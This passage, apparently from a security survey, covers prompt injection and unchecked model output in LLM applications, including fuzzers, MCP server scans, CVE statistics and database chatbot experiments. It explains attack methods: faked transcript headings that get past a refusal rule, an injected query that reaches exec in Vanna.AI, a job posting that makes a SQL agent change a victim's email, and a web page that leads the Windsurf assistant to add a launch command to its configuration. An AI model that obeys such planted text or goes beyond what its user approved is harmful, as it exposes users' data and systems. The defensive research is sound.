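The attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 applications, or a third. This share can't be generalized to all LLM applications, because the researchers chose ones that seemed likely to have the flaw. Of the 34 applications where the attacks failed, 13 were malfunctioning and another ten could not run code. Leaving out only the malfunctioning ones raises the success rate to 17 out of 38, or 45%. The researchers credited a protective design in just two cases. It ran the generated code in the user's own browser, where an attacker could harm only their own machine.

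These findings all date from the GPT-3.5 era. Newer models may refuse more of these prompts, but a framework that runs code without checking it still depends on the model to refuse.

### Writing prompts that reach a sink

LLMSmith used prepared prompts and much manual work. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which automates more of the process. AgentFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that sends many varied inputs to another program and watches for failures. Traditional fuzzers change inputs by flipping bits, which mostly produces typos in a prompt. AgentFuzz has to vary the prompt's meaning, because an agent (an application in which the model chooses the actions) calls tools based on what a request means.

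It also begins by tracing calls backwards from each sink. Developers usually name functions after what they do, so AgentFuzz gives the names along the chain to a model, which writes a request that the vulnerable tool would naturally handle. AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent, records which functions run, and calculates a score. With the settings that Liu, Zhang and colleagues used, the score is

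F = 0.5*S* + 0.5/*x* − (0.2*n* + 0.1*m*).

*S* is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target chain. The distance *x* is the number of steps left to the sink along known paths in the code. If no known path exists, *x* is infinite and its term is zero. *n* and *m* are the numbers of times AgentFuzz has selected this prompt and this chain, respectively.

Suppose the sink is in a document-search tool that checks permissions, and a prompt makes the agent call an ordinary document search instead. The prompt might get a rating of 8, and with no known path to the sink, its score is 4. A prompt that only triggers a web search might get a rating of 2 and a score of 1, so AgentFuzz continues with the document-search prompt. Once it has selected that prompt three times and the chain five times, the penalty is 1.1 and the score drops to 2.9, which gives other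 prompts a chance of being selected. The distance term adds at most 0.5 for any prompt still a step or more from the sink, so the score depends mostly on the rating.

AgentFuzz then refines the selected prompt. If the agent called the wrong tool, a model rewrites the request. If it called the right tool but a condition in the code kept execution from reaching the sink, a solver calculates a value that would satisfy the condition. In one real agent, a search tool ran part of its input as code, but only if the input contained a certain label. AgentFuzz can derive such a label from the code, find the words of the prompt that became the tool's input, and replace them. Finally, it inserts a harmless test value and checks whether it reaches the sink.

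The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents that had web interfaces and at least 1,000 GitHub stars. The agents contained 828 sinks. AgentFuzz reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 agents, and the researchers confirmed each one by reading the code and attacking a local copy. Fourteen of the attacks needed additional text to override the model's instructions, and five had to escape a sandbox. Both AgentFuzz and the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

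### How often the check was missing

Only 34 of the 828 sinks, about 4%, were exploitable. An attacker could not reach most of the dangerous operations in these agents, at least with a single prompt, so counting dangerous calls would greatly exaggerate the problem.

It would also be useful to know how often developers had included an adequate check where one was needed. The researchers examined 83 of the sinks that AgentFuzz had not reported. In 78 of them the user could not influence the value at all. Four had a strict check, such as a rule that admitted only certain numbers. The last was a real flaw that AgentFuzz had missed because the attack required two messages. (*ChainFuzzer* (2026) is a later tool for flaws that arise across several tools in a workflow.)

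If the sample is representative, about 38 of the 794 unreported sinks have an adequate check and about ten more are flaws. Together with the 34 known flaws, this would mean that developers got the check wrong or left it out at slightly more than half of the sinks that a user's text could reach. This estimate rests on five cases and could be far off, but it is closer to a failure rate for developers than the raw number of flaws.

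Many of the flaws were also easy to trigger. When the researchers switched off all refinement, the initial prompts still triggered 25 of the 34.

According to the paper, developers often told the model to reject dangerous requests even where ordinary code could have done the checking. TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, instructed its planning component to refuse requests with potential security risks, but AgentFuzz still found a flaw in the agent. The prompt shows that the developer assumed the model would screen requests, which a missing check alone would not normally reveal.

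Some developers also isolated only part of their application. They ran generated code in containers but left exploitable sinks elsewhere, for example in the component that interprets the model's reply. LLMSmith had found no flaws in AutoGPT because the project used a container, but AgentFuzz found three.

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, a similar fuzzer that looks for requests that make an agent use up its resources. It found 36 new flaws of this type in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. The missing check concerns how much the agent may consume rather than the content of a value, so a filter for malicious code would do little against these flaws.

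### Why the false-alarm rates disagree

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMSmith on their 20 agents. Only ten of its 342 warnings were correct, a precision of 2.9%, whereas about 86% of the chains in LLMSmith's own evaluation led to code execution.

Both figures could be right, because the two teams searched different kinds of code. Several of the frameworks in the original study had features designed to run model-written programs, so a path from an entry point to `exec` was usually a flaw. A complete agent, by contrast, has many sinks that receive fixed or internal values. LLMSmith also matches functions by name, which produces false connections when two functions share a name, and it does not recognize developers' custom checks.

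It also missed 25 of the 35 known flaws. Sixteen involved sinks outside its list of three, and nine involved indirect calls, where the program chooses which function to call at run time. AgentFuzz handles indirect calls better because it runs the agent.

AgentFuzz had no false alarms, which is plausible because it reports a flaw only after a test value has reached the sink. Its 97% detection rate is less informative, because AgentFuzz itself had already found 34 of the 35 known flaws in the test, so a high rate was almost certain.

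### ChatGPT's plugins

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined the ChatGPT plugins available in June 2023 without access to their source code. They listed ways that users, plugins and the platform could attack one another, and revised the list as they compared it with real plugins.

They argued that a platform could not simply trust plugins, because outside developers wrote them. The plugins also described themselves to the model in ordinary language, which the model could interpret in unintended ways. The review found real plugins that showed the potential for such attacks, including some that asked users for the login details for their own servers. It did not establish that the developers meant harm, and it was not designed to measure how common the problems were.

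OpenAI retired those plugins in 2024 in favor of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that can call outside services. In 2025 it introduced ChatGPT apps that connect through MCP. The problem of trusting tools written by strangers has therefore largely moved to MCP servers, many of which have public code.

### The largest scan of MCP servers

MCP specifies the format of a tool call but does not enforce limits on what a tool may do with the arguments. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *VIPER-MCP* that the protocol implicitly leaves the application that hosts the model to construct safe arguments. A tool server's author may therefore expect the application to send safe values, while the application's developer expects the server to check them.

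The team collected 47,647 repositories from GitHub, removed those that were not servers or used other programming languages, and scanned the remaining 39,884. They looked for three flaws. Command injection lets an argument become part of a system command. Path traversal lets a file name lead outside the intended folder. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes the server fetch an address the attacker chooses, possibly on a private network. The team did not count tools whose declared purpose is to run commands.

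The scanner, also called VIPER-MCP, uses CodeQL to trace each tool's parameters to possible sinks and ignores paths with a recognized check. It then starts the server, connects it to a model acting as an ordinary agent, and sends the model prompts designed to reach the sink. It improves the prompts through a feedback loop like the one in AgentFuzz. The researchers counted a flaw only if the attack had an observable effect.

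Source-code analysis found 106 previously unknown flaws. One was in bytebot, an agent with 11,000 stars that operates a computer's desktop. Its file-writing tool inserted an unchecked file path into a system command, which ran with full administrator rights inside the container.

A flaw in the lanhu-mcp server is a clear example of unchecked trust. One of its tools takes a web address that should contain a numeric project ID, and uses the ID to build a file path without checking that it is a number. When VIPER-MCP replaced the number with a path fragment, the model silently changed it back to an ordinary number. The attack reached the file system on the fourth attempt and had an observable effect on the fifth. With another server, context-sync, the model kept neutralizing special characters, and the attack took eight rounds to succeed.

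The model was accidentally filtering out bad input. A developer who tested lanhu-mcp through a chatbot might never notice the missing check, because the model would keep supplying proper numbers. An attacker who can send requests directly to the server can bypass the model.

The choice of model made little difference in a separate test by Sun and colleagues, who tried five models as the agent, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on 130 servers with known flaws. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attack prompts, attacks succeeded on 83 to 88 servers, depending on the agent model. In the OpenClaw results of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, most of the reported attacks failed against 2025 models. Xu and colleagues were reproducing published attacks, while VIPER-MCP adapts its prompts after each failure. The choice of model may therefore protect more reliably against known attacks than against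 an attacker who keeps revising the prompts.

### What 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories means

If every flaw was in a different repository, the scan found new flaws in about one in 376 repositories. This is a minimum because it leaves out flaws that were already public, SQL injection and other flaw types that VIPER-MCP does not cover, and servers that depend on outside services and would not start in the test environment.

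The denominator is also inflated. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 8,401 valid projects from six markets and classed more than half of them as low-value or abandoned. A percentage of repositories gives a flaw in an abandoned project, which poses little risk to anyone, the same weight as a flaw in a popular server that could affect thousands of people. The study also found promising use of input-validation frameworks in some programming languages, along with risky exposure of sensitive functions.

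Scans that do not confirm their findings can produce much higher rates. Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on the 130 flawed servers and on 130 others in which two experts had found no exploitable flaw of this type.

| Scanner | False alarms in 130 sound servers | Missed among 130 flawed servers |
|---|---:|---:|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 | 95 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 | 83 |

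Cisco's tool mainly assesses descriptions and settings, so it tends to flag powerful tools that are secure and to miss code flaws in tools with harmless descriptions. MCPSafetyScanner probes the running server but doesn't use the source code to guide its tests.

The comparison favors VIPER-MCP because the tool itself found 67 of the 130 flawed servers. Its ten misses involved types of flaw it does not cover, so they must all be among the 63 servers from public records. It missed 16% of those, about twice the 7.7% that the paper reports for the whole set.

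Even so, the false alarms have a large effect when flaws are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 servers are flawed. At the rates in the table, Cisco's scanner would correctly flag about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 2,440 of the other 9,900. It would report a quarter of all servers as vulnerable, and roughly 99% of its warnings would be wrong. A survey that counts unconfirmed warnings could therefore report a high vulnerability rate that consists mostly of false alarms.

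*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) used CodeQL and other static analysis to measure how common known types of weakness are in open-source MCP servers. Sun and colleagues list it among the methods that raise alerts without confirming that an agent can trigger the flaw. Such a survey can help researchers decide where to look, and it can cover more types of weakness than a tool that has to demonstrate each attack.

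### Servers that do not check who is calling

None of the tools described so far would flag the shop's `get_order` function, because it contains no injection flaw. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude authentication and logic flaws. To find the missing ownership check, a tool would need information about who owns the order, which may not be anywhere in the code.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines how MCP servers establish who is calling. On Android, the operating system controls access to sensitive resources such as contacts or the camera. MCP has no central control, so each server's developer has to write the authorization. The paper describes three approaches. Some servers perform no authorization and trust every call. Many authorize access once, store the resulting credentials, and reuse them for later calls regardless of who makes them. A smaller number tie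 authorization to the caller and require it again for each new caller.

Storing the credentials can become a problem when one person uses more than one agent. Suppose someone connects a server to their calendar, approves access for one agent, and later installs a second agent that reads public web pages. If the second agent can reach the same server, it can use the calendar too, although nobody approved that. The server did check authorization, but only for the first agent. A scan that only looked for an authorization step would classify this server as safe.

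A more basic problem is that many servers on the internet offer their tools without authentication, so they do not check who is calling. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) started from 28,715 possible addresses, confirmed 7,973 live servers by contacting them, and found that many were open in this way. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers and found one that exposed real sensitive information. An open server is not necessarily dangerous, since a weather service, for example, may hold no sensitive information.

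The servers that did authenticate callers relied mainly on fixed keys or on OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a service limited access to an account. A fixed key shared by a whole application does not identify the person making the request, so a server that receives only that key has the same problem as the shop's plugin.

### From public code to products in use

The studies of MCP count different things. Sun and colleagues counted 39,884 repositories, and the authentication study counted 7,973 live servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 active servers in July 2026, using sources such as package registries and internet-wide scans, and tested 414 of them while they were running. It also cites a May 2026 estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints. The 640 servers would be about 3% of that, so they may not be typical.

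A flaw in a repository may never be exposed to the internet. Exposure depends on network settings, database permissions and the other tools connected to the agent, which the repository usually does not record. A source-code scan gives the same result whether an operator runs the server on a laptop for personal use, in a container with nothing worth stealing, or on a company network with access to customer records.

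LLMSmith's search began with 453 repositories that used vulnerable functions and ended with 24 applications that the researchers could test, of which 14 were exploitable. The relevant figure could be 453 or 14, depending on whether the question is about the use of dangerous functions or about demonstrated attacks. Neither figure includes private installations, which leave no public link to follow.

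There is even less evidence on closed products. In LLMSmith's tests, attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications with public code (58.3%) but only three of the 27 without it (11.1%). Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of attacking an application without seeing its code, but some of it must have another cause, because nine of the 27 could not run code at all. Even if the 27 had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 29%.

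Commercial developers may have security teams that catch these mistakes, or they may make the same mistakes where outsiders cannot find them. Source-code studies cannot show which is more common, because that would take access to private code or permission to test the running products. Many commercial developers also build on the open-source frameworks that these studies examined, and they would inherit the frameworks' flaws unless they added their own checks.

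## What vulnerability records show, and who is held responsible

Researchers who find a flaw in published software can have it listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. The entries, also called CVEs, cover flaws found by any method, including ones that automated scans would miss. But each entry lists the products affected, and the check missing from an LLM application may not be the responsibility of any one product. The catalogue therefore documents individual cases of unchecked trust better than it shows how common the problem is.

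### 529 flaws from 2023 and 2024

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, searched GitHub for active, popular projects used to build or run LLM systems. They then found 4,157 reports about these projects in seven sources, including the CVE list, GitHub's advisories and huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Removing duplicates, irrelevant reports and anything older than ChatGPT left 597 reports, and 529 of those were relevant and detailed enough to classify. The paper counts 77 affected projects. A later comparison by Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, counts 75 and dates the flaws to 2023 and 2024.

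Two researchers labelled the reports independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.65 on the first batch. It rose to 0.91 on the second, after they clarified their definitions, and stayed above 0.8 from then on.

They judged 431 of the flaws (81.5%) to be ordinary ones that could occur in any software and 98 (18.5%) to be specific to LLM systems.

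| Cause of the LLM-specific flaws | Flaws | Share of all 529 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets | 54 | 10.2% |
| Unvalidated model output | 24 | 4.5% |
| Faults in platforms for managing LLM workflows | 16 | 3.0% |
| Insecure communication during distributed training | 4 | 0.8% |

The 24 flaws from unvalidated output are clear cases of downward trust. In 11, the application ran the model's output as code or a command, and in five, as a database query. Four let an attacker manipulate files, three put a script into a web page, and one made a server fetch an address the attacker chose.

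Most of the other 74 have little to do with a model's output. In 28 of them, software loads a model file without checking it, so a malicious file can run code before the model produces any output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 workflow faults are traditional ones, but count them as LLM-specific because of what an attacker could reach. One of these faults let users of the Lunary platform edit or delete other organizations' prompts. The same kind of ownership check was missing from the shop's order lookup, but Lunary's fault was in a management tool instead of a tool call.

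### Why most of them were ordinary

An LLM application consists mostly of ordinary software, such as login pages, file uploads, settings and logs. Applications and their front ends accounted for 210 of the 529 flaws, and logging and operations tools for another 124. The most common type of ordinary flaw was path traversal (121), followed by injection that did not depend on a model (91) and faulty access control (76). Attackers can usually exploit such flaws without involving the model. Ma and colleagues cite Open WebUI, a chat interface in which an attacker could write files through an ordinary API request.

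The people who looked for the flaws may also have affected the mix of types found. About two thirds of the final set (348 of 529) came from huntr, which pays per flaw and so gives people good reason to look for familiar types that are quick to demonstrate. Plugins and tool-calling frameworks contributed only four flaws, from three projects. The records mostly predate the spread of MCP, so that number is of little use for judging today's tools.

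Ordinary flaws are still common. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 internet-reachable LLM services and found that 45.6% had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. They identified the software from signs such as its page title, then read its version number. This method would miss a flaw like the shop's, which can't be identified from a version number.

### Counts that reach into 2025 and 2026

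Ma and colleagues applied a stricter test to 2,888 flaws in 230 components, reported from 2023 to 2025. Five researchers reconstructed how each attack worked and counted a flaw only if the attack had to involve a model. Of these flaws, 41 (1.4%) qualified. The application ran model-written code in 20 of them and model-written queries in seven. Another seven involved a model's choice of tools or arguments, four involved unsafe display of its output, and three involved code that parsed the output. The team left out unclear cases, so 41 is a conservative count. They also report that only 11 of the 1,229 flaws in LLMSCBench, an earlier collection, needed a model.

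The most recent count comes from Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "gpt" and "langchain" and found 295, of which 260 concerned software built for LLMs or often used with them. They drew 100 of those 260 at random and assigned each to one or more of OWASP's 2025 categories. Twelve involved improper output handling, and ten of those also involved prompt injection. The most common category was supply chain, with 44.

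| Collection | Period | Flaws examined | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Wang and colleagues | 2023–2024 | 529 | Unvalidated model output as the root cause | 24 (4.5%) |
| LLMSCBench | 2008–2025 | 1,229 | Attacks that need a model | 11 (0.9%) |
| Ma and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 2,888 | Attacks that need a model | 41 (1.4%) |
| Shifat and colleagues | January 2025–January 2026 | 100 | Improper output handling, among other labels | 12 (12%) |

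The studies counted flaws differently, so the last column does not establish a rising trend. Ma and colleagues divided by all the flaws in each component, including 2,772 that they judged unrelated to LLMs. Dividing by the remaining 116 would raise their share from 1.4% to 35%. Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels per advisory, which makes any one label more common than it would be if each advisory were assigned a single root cause. In all these studies, flaws in handling model output are a minority of the published flaws. Shifat and colleagues also found no new type of coding mistake, which fits Harang's view that the problems are old and only the way attackers reach them has changed.

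The minority of flaws that needed a model may be more serious than average. Of these 41 flaws, 21 were rated critical. The comparison with other flaws is less clear because the paper's abstract and results section give different figures for the gap. About half of the 41 let an attacker run code, which tends to get a high severity rating with or without a model.

These flaws also seem harder to repair. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of coding agents and models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, and found that the agents repaired these flaws less often than conventional ones. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. One would expect this if the dangerous operation is also the feature users want, as in a tool that answers questions by running generated code.

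### MITRE's categories for generative AI

A CVE number identifies a specific flaw, while MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies types of mistake. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. A new CWE category for unchecked trust could help researchers find cases of it, if people who file CVEs use the category.

CWE-1426, the entry on unvalidated model output, dates from July 2024 and corresponds to downward trust. MITRE's CWE-1427, from November 2024, roughly corresponds to upward trust. It covers prompts built so that the model can't distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. According to the entry's description, developers should treat outside sources as potentially malicious, but its notes say another category may be needed if the prompt included third-party text that the developer should not have trusted. An instruction hidden in the shop's delivery note could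 therefore fall outside CWE-1427.

MITRE allows people to use CWE-1427 for real vulnerabilities but discourages using CWE-1426, because it may still revise that entry and people often misinterpret it. It advises analysts to look for the underlying mistake instead, which might be code injection (CWE-94) if the product runs the output, or improper encoding (CWE-116) if it displays the output without making markup harmless. This is reasonable advice for a programmer who has to fix the flaw, but the resulting label doesn't show that a model was involved.

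As a result, hardly anyone uses CWE-1426. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only three flaws under it. One let users of the messaging platform Mattermost find out when others had read a channel, and Mattermost's developers describe it as a failure to enforce access permissions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a similar listing, has 29 flaws under CWE-1427. Searching by these labels would miss most of the cases Ma and colleagues found by hand.

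In April 2026 MITRE published a list of 17 weaknesses that matter for AI products. According to its *CWE VIEW*, only four are specific to AI: the two above, unsafe model settings, and poor handling of inputs altered to fool a recognition system. The other 13 are general, including code injection and the missing authorization that affected the shop. MITRE also considers the distinction between instructions and data less fundamental than AI researchers do, because it classifies insecure behavior regardless of its cause.

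MITRE's proposed fixes for CWE-1427 vary in strength. In one example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. The fix is to reject any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits, which prevents an attacker from injecting instructions. In another example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its prompt. MITRE first proposes instructing the agent not to reveal the token and claims that this greatly reduces the risk, although NCC Group would call such an instruction a suggestion. MITRE then proposes a stronger fix, which is to keep the token out of the prompt.

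### From a question to running code in Vanna.AI

Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people query a database in ordinary language. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), a report by a software-security company, explains how an attacker could run code on the machine that hosted it. The flaw became CVE-2024-5565. A request passed through these steps:

1. The user asked a question, and Vanna put it into a prompt that asked a model for an SQL query.
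2. Vanna ran the query on the database and received a table of results.
3. Unless the application's developer had turned charts off, Vanna wrote a second prompt. It contained the question, the query and a description of the table's columns, and asked for Python code to draw a chart.
4. Vanna extracted the code from the model's reply and ran it with `exec`.

JFrog's researchers first told the model to disregard all previous instructions and laugh. The model returned laughter, but the database rejected the reply because it was not valid SQL. The database stopped the attack by accident, much as the model did in the lanhu-mcp case when it kept correcting the attacker's input.

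They then asked for a valid query that only returned a piece of text, an instruction to add a certain line to every answer. Because the query was valid, the database accepted it, and Vanna copied the query, including the instruction, into the second prompt. The model added the line to its chart code, and `exec` ran it. The researchers' line only listed the files in a folder, but an attacker could have run any Python code.

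A check at the database could not have determined whether that text was safe, because it became dangerous only in the next prompt. The decisive failure came just before `exec`, when Vanna's `_sanitize_plotly_code` function let the extra line in the chart code through. Running the code in an isolated environment would have limited the damage even if the model followed the attacker's instruction.

After JFrog reported the flaw, Vanna's maintainer published a hardening guide on preventing such attacks. JFrog recommends isolating the code, checking the model's output and not relying on instructions in the prompt. A guide leaves this work to each application's developer, who may not know it is necessary. Charts were on by default, so a developer who only wanted SQL queries could have exposed `exec` without deciding to run generated code.

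MITRE lists what appears to be this flaw as an example of CWE-1427 and describes it as a chain in which prompt injection leads to code injection. The flaw also has a second number, CVE-2024-5826, because another researcher, Tong Liu, found it independently through huntr. A study that did not merge the two entries would count it twice.

### Flaws without a product to blame

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* notes that CVE policy requires a vulnerability to be a weakness in a product, and argues that models themselves should not have CVEs. The CVE programme's AI working group held a similar opinion and found that most issues arise in the applications of models, according to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the catalogue. This view has a good practical case, because a developer can release a corrected version of a framework and users can check whether they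 have it.

The CVE system works less well when each component behaves as its developer intended. If the shop had bought its plugin from another company, the plugin's developer could say it correctly returns whatever order the application requests. The application's developer could answer that a plugin handling customer records ought to check who owns them. Neither would necessarily report a flaw in their own product. If the shop had written both parts itself, no one else would be running the code, so there would be little reason to list the flaw. Some hosted services receive CVEs, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did for the EchoLeak attack, but a shop's private chatbot is unlikely to.

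Documentation can also affect what goes into the catalogue. CVE Program guidance advises against assigning a number when an attacker could reach the software only in an installation that is "unsupported or lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". This keeps out flaws that exist only in contrived setups. But if a library's manual tells developers to run generated code only in an isolated environment, an installation without one could count as unsupported, and a flaw like Vanna's might not receive a number. The guidance does not cover such a case, so it is unclear how often this happens.

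Even when a flaw has been catalogued, its record may not mention the model. Shifat and colleagues note that GitHub's advisories have no field for it. In one case they describe, the advisory correctly labels a flaw in the spacy-llm library as code injection, but the label omits the path through prompt templates and generated content. Researchers have to reconstruct such paths themselves or automate the work. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) automates it with a multi-agent system that sorts CVEs by their connection to AI.

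For these reasons, the counts probably understate how common unchecked trust is. Duplicate entries inflate them, but seem unlikely to make up for the private applications that never appear in the catalogue.

### The dispute over MCP's launch commands

OWASP's definition of improper output handling calls for validating output before it passes to other components, but doesn't specify which developer has to write the check. A 2026 dispute about MCP shows how much this can matter.

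Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. In an arrangement called STDIO, an application starts the server as a local program and exchanges messages with it directly. The start command is usually in a configuration file, and the application runs whatever command it finds there. The company OX Security argued that anyone who can influence the configuration can therefore run commands on the computer.

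bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes an attack on Windsurf, a code editor with an AI assistant. A developer visits a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The assistant reads the page and proposes a change to the MCP configuration file, adding a command that the attacker chose. Windsurf applied the change and ran the command at once, without asking the developer. The attacker's text thus passed from a web page through the model into a file, and from there to the operating system. No layer checked whether the developer wanted the new server.

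According to bdtechtalks, Anthropic (which created MCP), LangChain and Microsoft all replied that the behavior was intended. But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes only the word "expected" to Anthropic on the record. According to OX, Anthropic considers STDIO a secure default and sanitizing inputs the developer's job.

The main argument for leaving the protocol unchanged is flexibility. Developers write servers in many languages and start them in many ways, so a standard that restricted startup commands would exclude some legitimate uses. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports a further argument from ARMO, another security company, that starting a local server is like installing a software package, which also means running a stranger's code. ARMO advises teams to vet servers as carefully as they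 vet packages.

OX argues that one change at the source would protect everyone who builds on the protocol. If 1,000 developers each built a product on it and 95% of them wrote the right check, fifty products would still be vulnerable. A safe default in the shared code would protect those fifty too, unless their developers turned it off. OX estimates up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. It also cites 150 million downloads of the affected packages, a figure that Patch Day Alert calls unverified, noting that automated systems inflate download counts.

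flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentary that takes OX's side, lists four proposed fixes:

- Applications would start servers only from a manifest, a file that declares in advance what may run, and not from arbitrary command strings.
- The protocol's software would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" explicitly before using commands with variable arguments.
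- Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

ARMO's comparison is convincing when a developer deliberately picks a server, but in the Windsurf attack the server came from a web page. Vetting packages does not help someone who never decided to install one. Not all of OX's fixes would have stopped the attack either. If the switch for dangerous mode were in the same configuration file, the assistant could change that too. A list of permitted programs is weak if it includes Python, which can run almost anything. A confirmation prompt in Windsurf would have addressed the problem more directly, and only Windsurf's developers could add it.

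OX's research led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical, in products such as LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise and Windsurf. OX regards these as one flaw in the protocol, but the CVE catalogue lists them as separate flaws in the products built on it, and each developer has to fix their own.

The companies that called the behavior intended do take responsibility for checks in their own products. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of 24 CVEs, includes a flaw in Anthropic's Git server that let an attacker bypass a restriction on file paths. Anthropic fixed it in a December 2025 release. GCVE's listing includes a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that let an attacker bypass a security feature. Microsoft attributed it to improper validation of AI output. In both cases, a protection in the product failed. STDIO had no such protection, since its purpose is to run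 the configured command, and this may be why the same companies judged it differently. Application developers who rely on STDIO therefore have to decide who may edit the configuration, and whether the model should be able to.

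## Experiments on test applications with databases and internal services

Vulnerability records cover many different products, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack worked because of the application, the model or the attacker's wording. Researchers can separate these causes by building a test application and keeping it fixed while they vary the attack or the model. Two experiments did this for downward trust, one with a chatbot that queried a database and the other with a chatbot that fetched web addresses. The researchers deliberately left checks out of the application code, so the model was the only safeguard.

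### How LangChain turned a question into a query

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a small job site with a chatbot. The site's database had a table of job postings and a table of users with their email addresses and phone numbers. The chatbot used LangChain and GPT-3.5, and its database account could read, change or delete anything. An extended version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), added tests of existing applications. Both versions used models from 2023 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date.

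Suppose a visitor asks for the five highest-paying jobs in London. LangChain produced the answer in three steps:

1. It built a prompt that told the model to act as a database expert, listed the tables and columns, and set out four headings: question, SQL query, query result and answer. The visitor's question went at the end. The model wrote a query, and LangChain cut it off there, because otherwise it would have invented a result as well.
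2. LangChain extracted the query from the model's text and ran it on the database.
3. LangChain added the real result to the prompt and called the model again. The model wrote the answer, and the site displayed it.

No code checked the query between the first two steps, which is an example of downward trust. The third step also involves upward trust because it puts text from the database in the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

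LangChain's "SQL chain" ran one query per question, while its "SQL agent" let the model run several and decide after each one what to do next.

### Requests in the chat and instructions in a job posting

The researchers chose seven attacks and repeated each one 30 times in the first study and 20 times in the second. Both studies report the same success rates.

| Attack | Where the attacker put the text | SQL chain | SQL agent |
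|---|---|---:|---:|
| Delete a table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change another user's record | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read the whole users table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a rule in the prompt | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a rule in the prompt | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Hide all the vacancies | Job posting | 100% | 60% |
| Change another user's email address | Job posting | Not possible | 100% |

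In the first three attacks, the visitor only had to ask, in SQL or plain English, because LangChain's standard prompt did not restrict what the model could write.

For the fourth attack, the researchers added a rule to the prompt that allowed only reading and told the model to answer any other request with a word of refusal. The rule stopped a visitor who told the model to ignore its instructions. It failed when the visitor imitated LangChain's headings, included an invented record of the forbidden command running successfully, and then repeated the command, because the model continued the pattern.

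The fifth attack concerned authorization. LangChain inserted the signed-in visitor's user ID into the prompt, with an instruction to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the ID to be both 1 and 2, which matched no rows. But when the visitor claimed to be user 2, the model left out the condition for user 1. The visitor could contradict the ID established at login because the application gave it to the model as text in the prompt.

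The last two attacks were indirect and used instructions in a job posting. The one that hid all the vacancies worked less reliably on the agent, which sometimes left out the malicious posting or listed it with the others.

Changing a user's email address took more than one query, so the attack required the agent. The attacker's job posting was written to look like the agent's working notes, so that the visitor's question seemed to have been answered already. This was followed by instructions to change a named user's email address, answer the original question again, and leave this posting out. The visitor received an ordinary list of jobs, while the victim's account now had the attacker's email address. A password reset link for that account would therefore go to the attacker.

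### The same attacks on other models and applications

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks with GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the agent. Every attack worked on the other models, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 carried out the email attack imperfectly. They changed the address but then either mentioned the change in their answer or kept repeating the update without answering. The researchers attributed this to trouble following complicated instructions, not to the models detecting the attack.

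GPT-4 was the hardest model to manipulate. The 2023 study could not reproduce the email attack on it, but the later study could. Better prompts or a different version of the model might explain the change. Either way, the first result was a poor predictor of what GPT-4 would resist.

The group also installed five open-source applications on its own machines and hired two security analysts to attack them, giving each analyst up to three hours per application. The analysts tried to change data through the chat, and to use stored text to manipulate an answer or make the application run extra queries. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that the researchers considered applicable.

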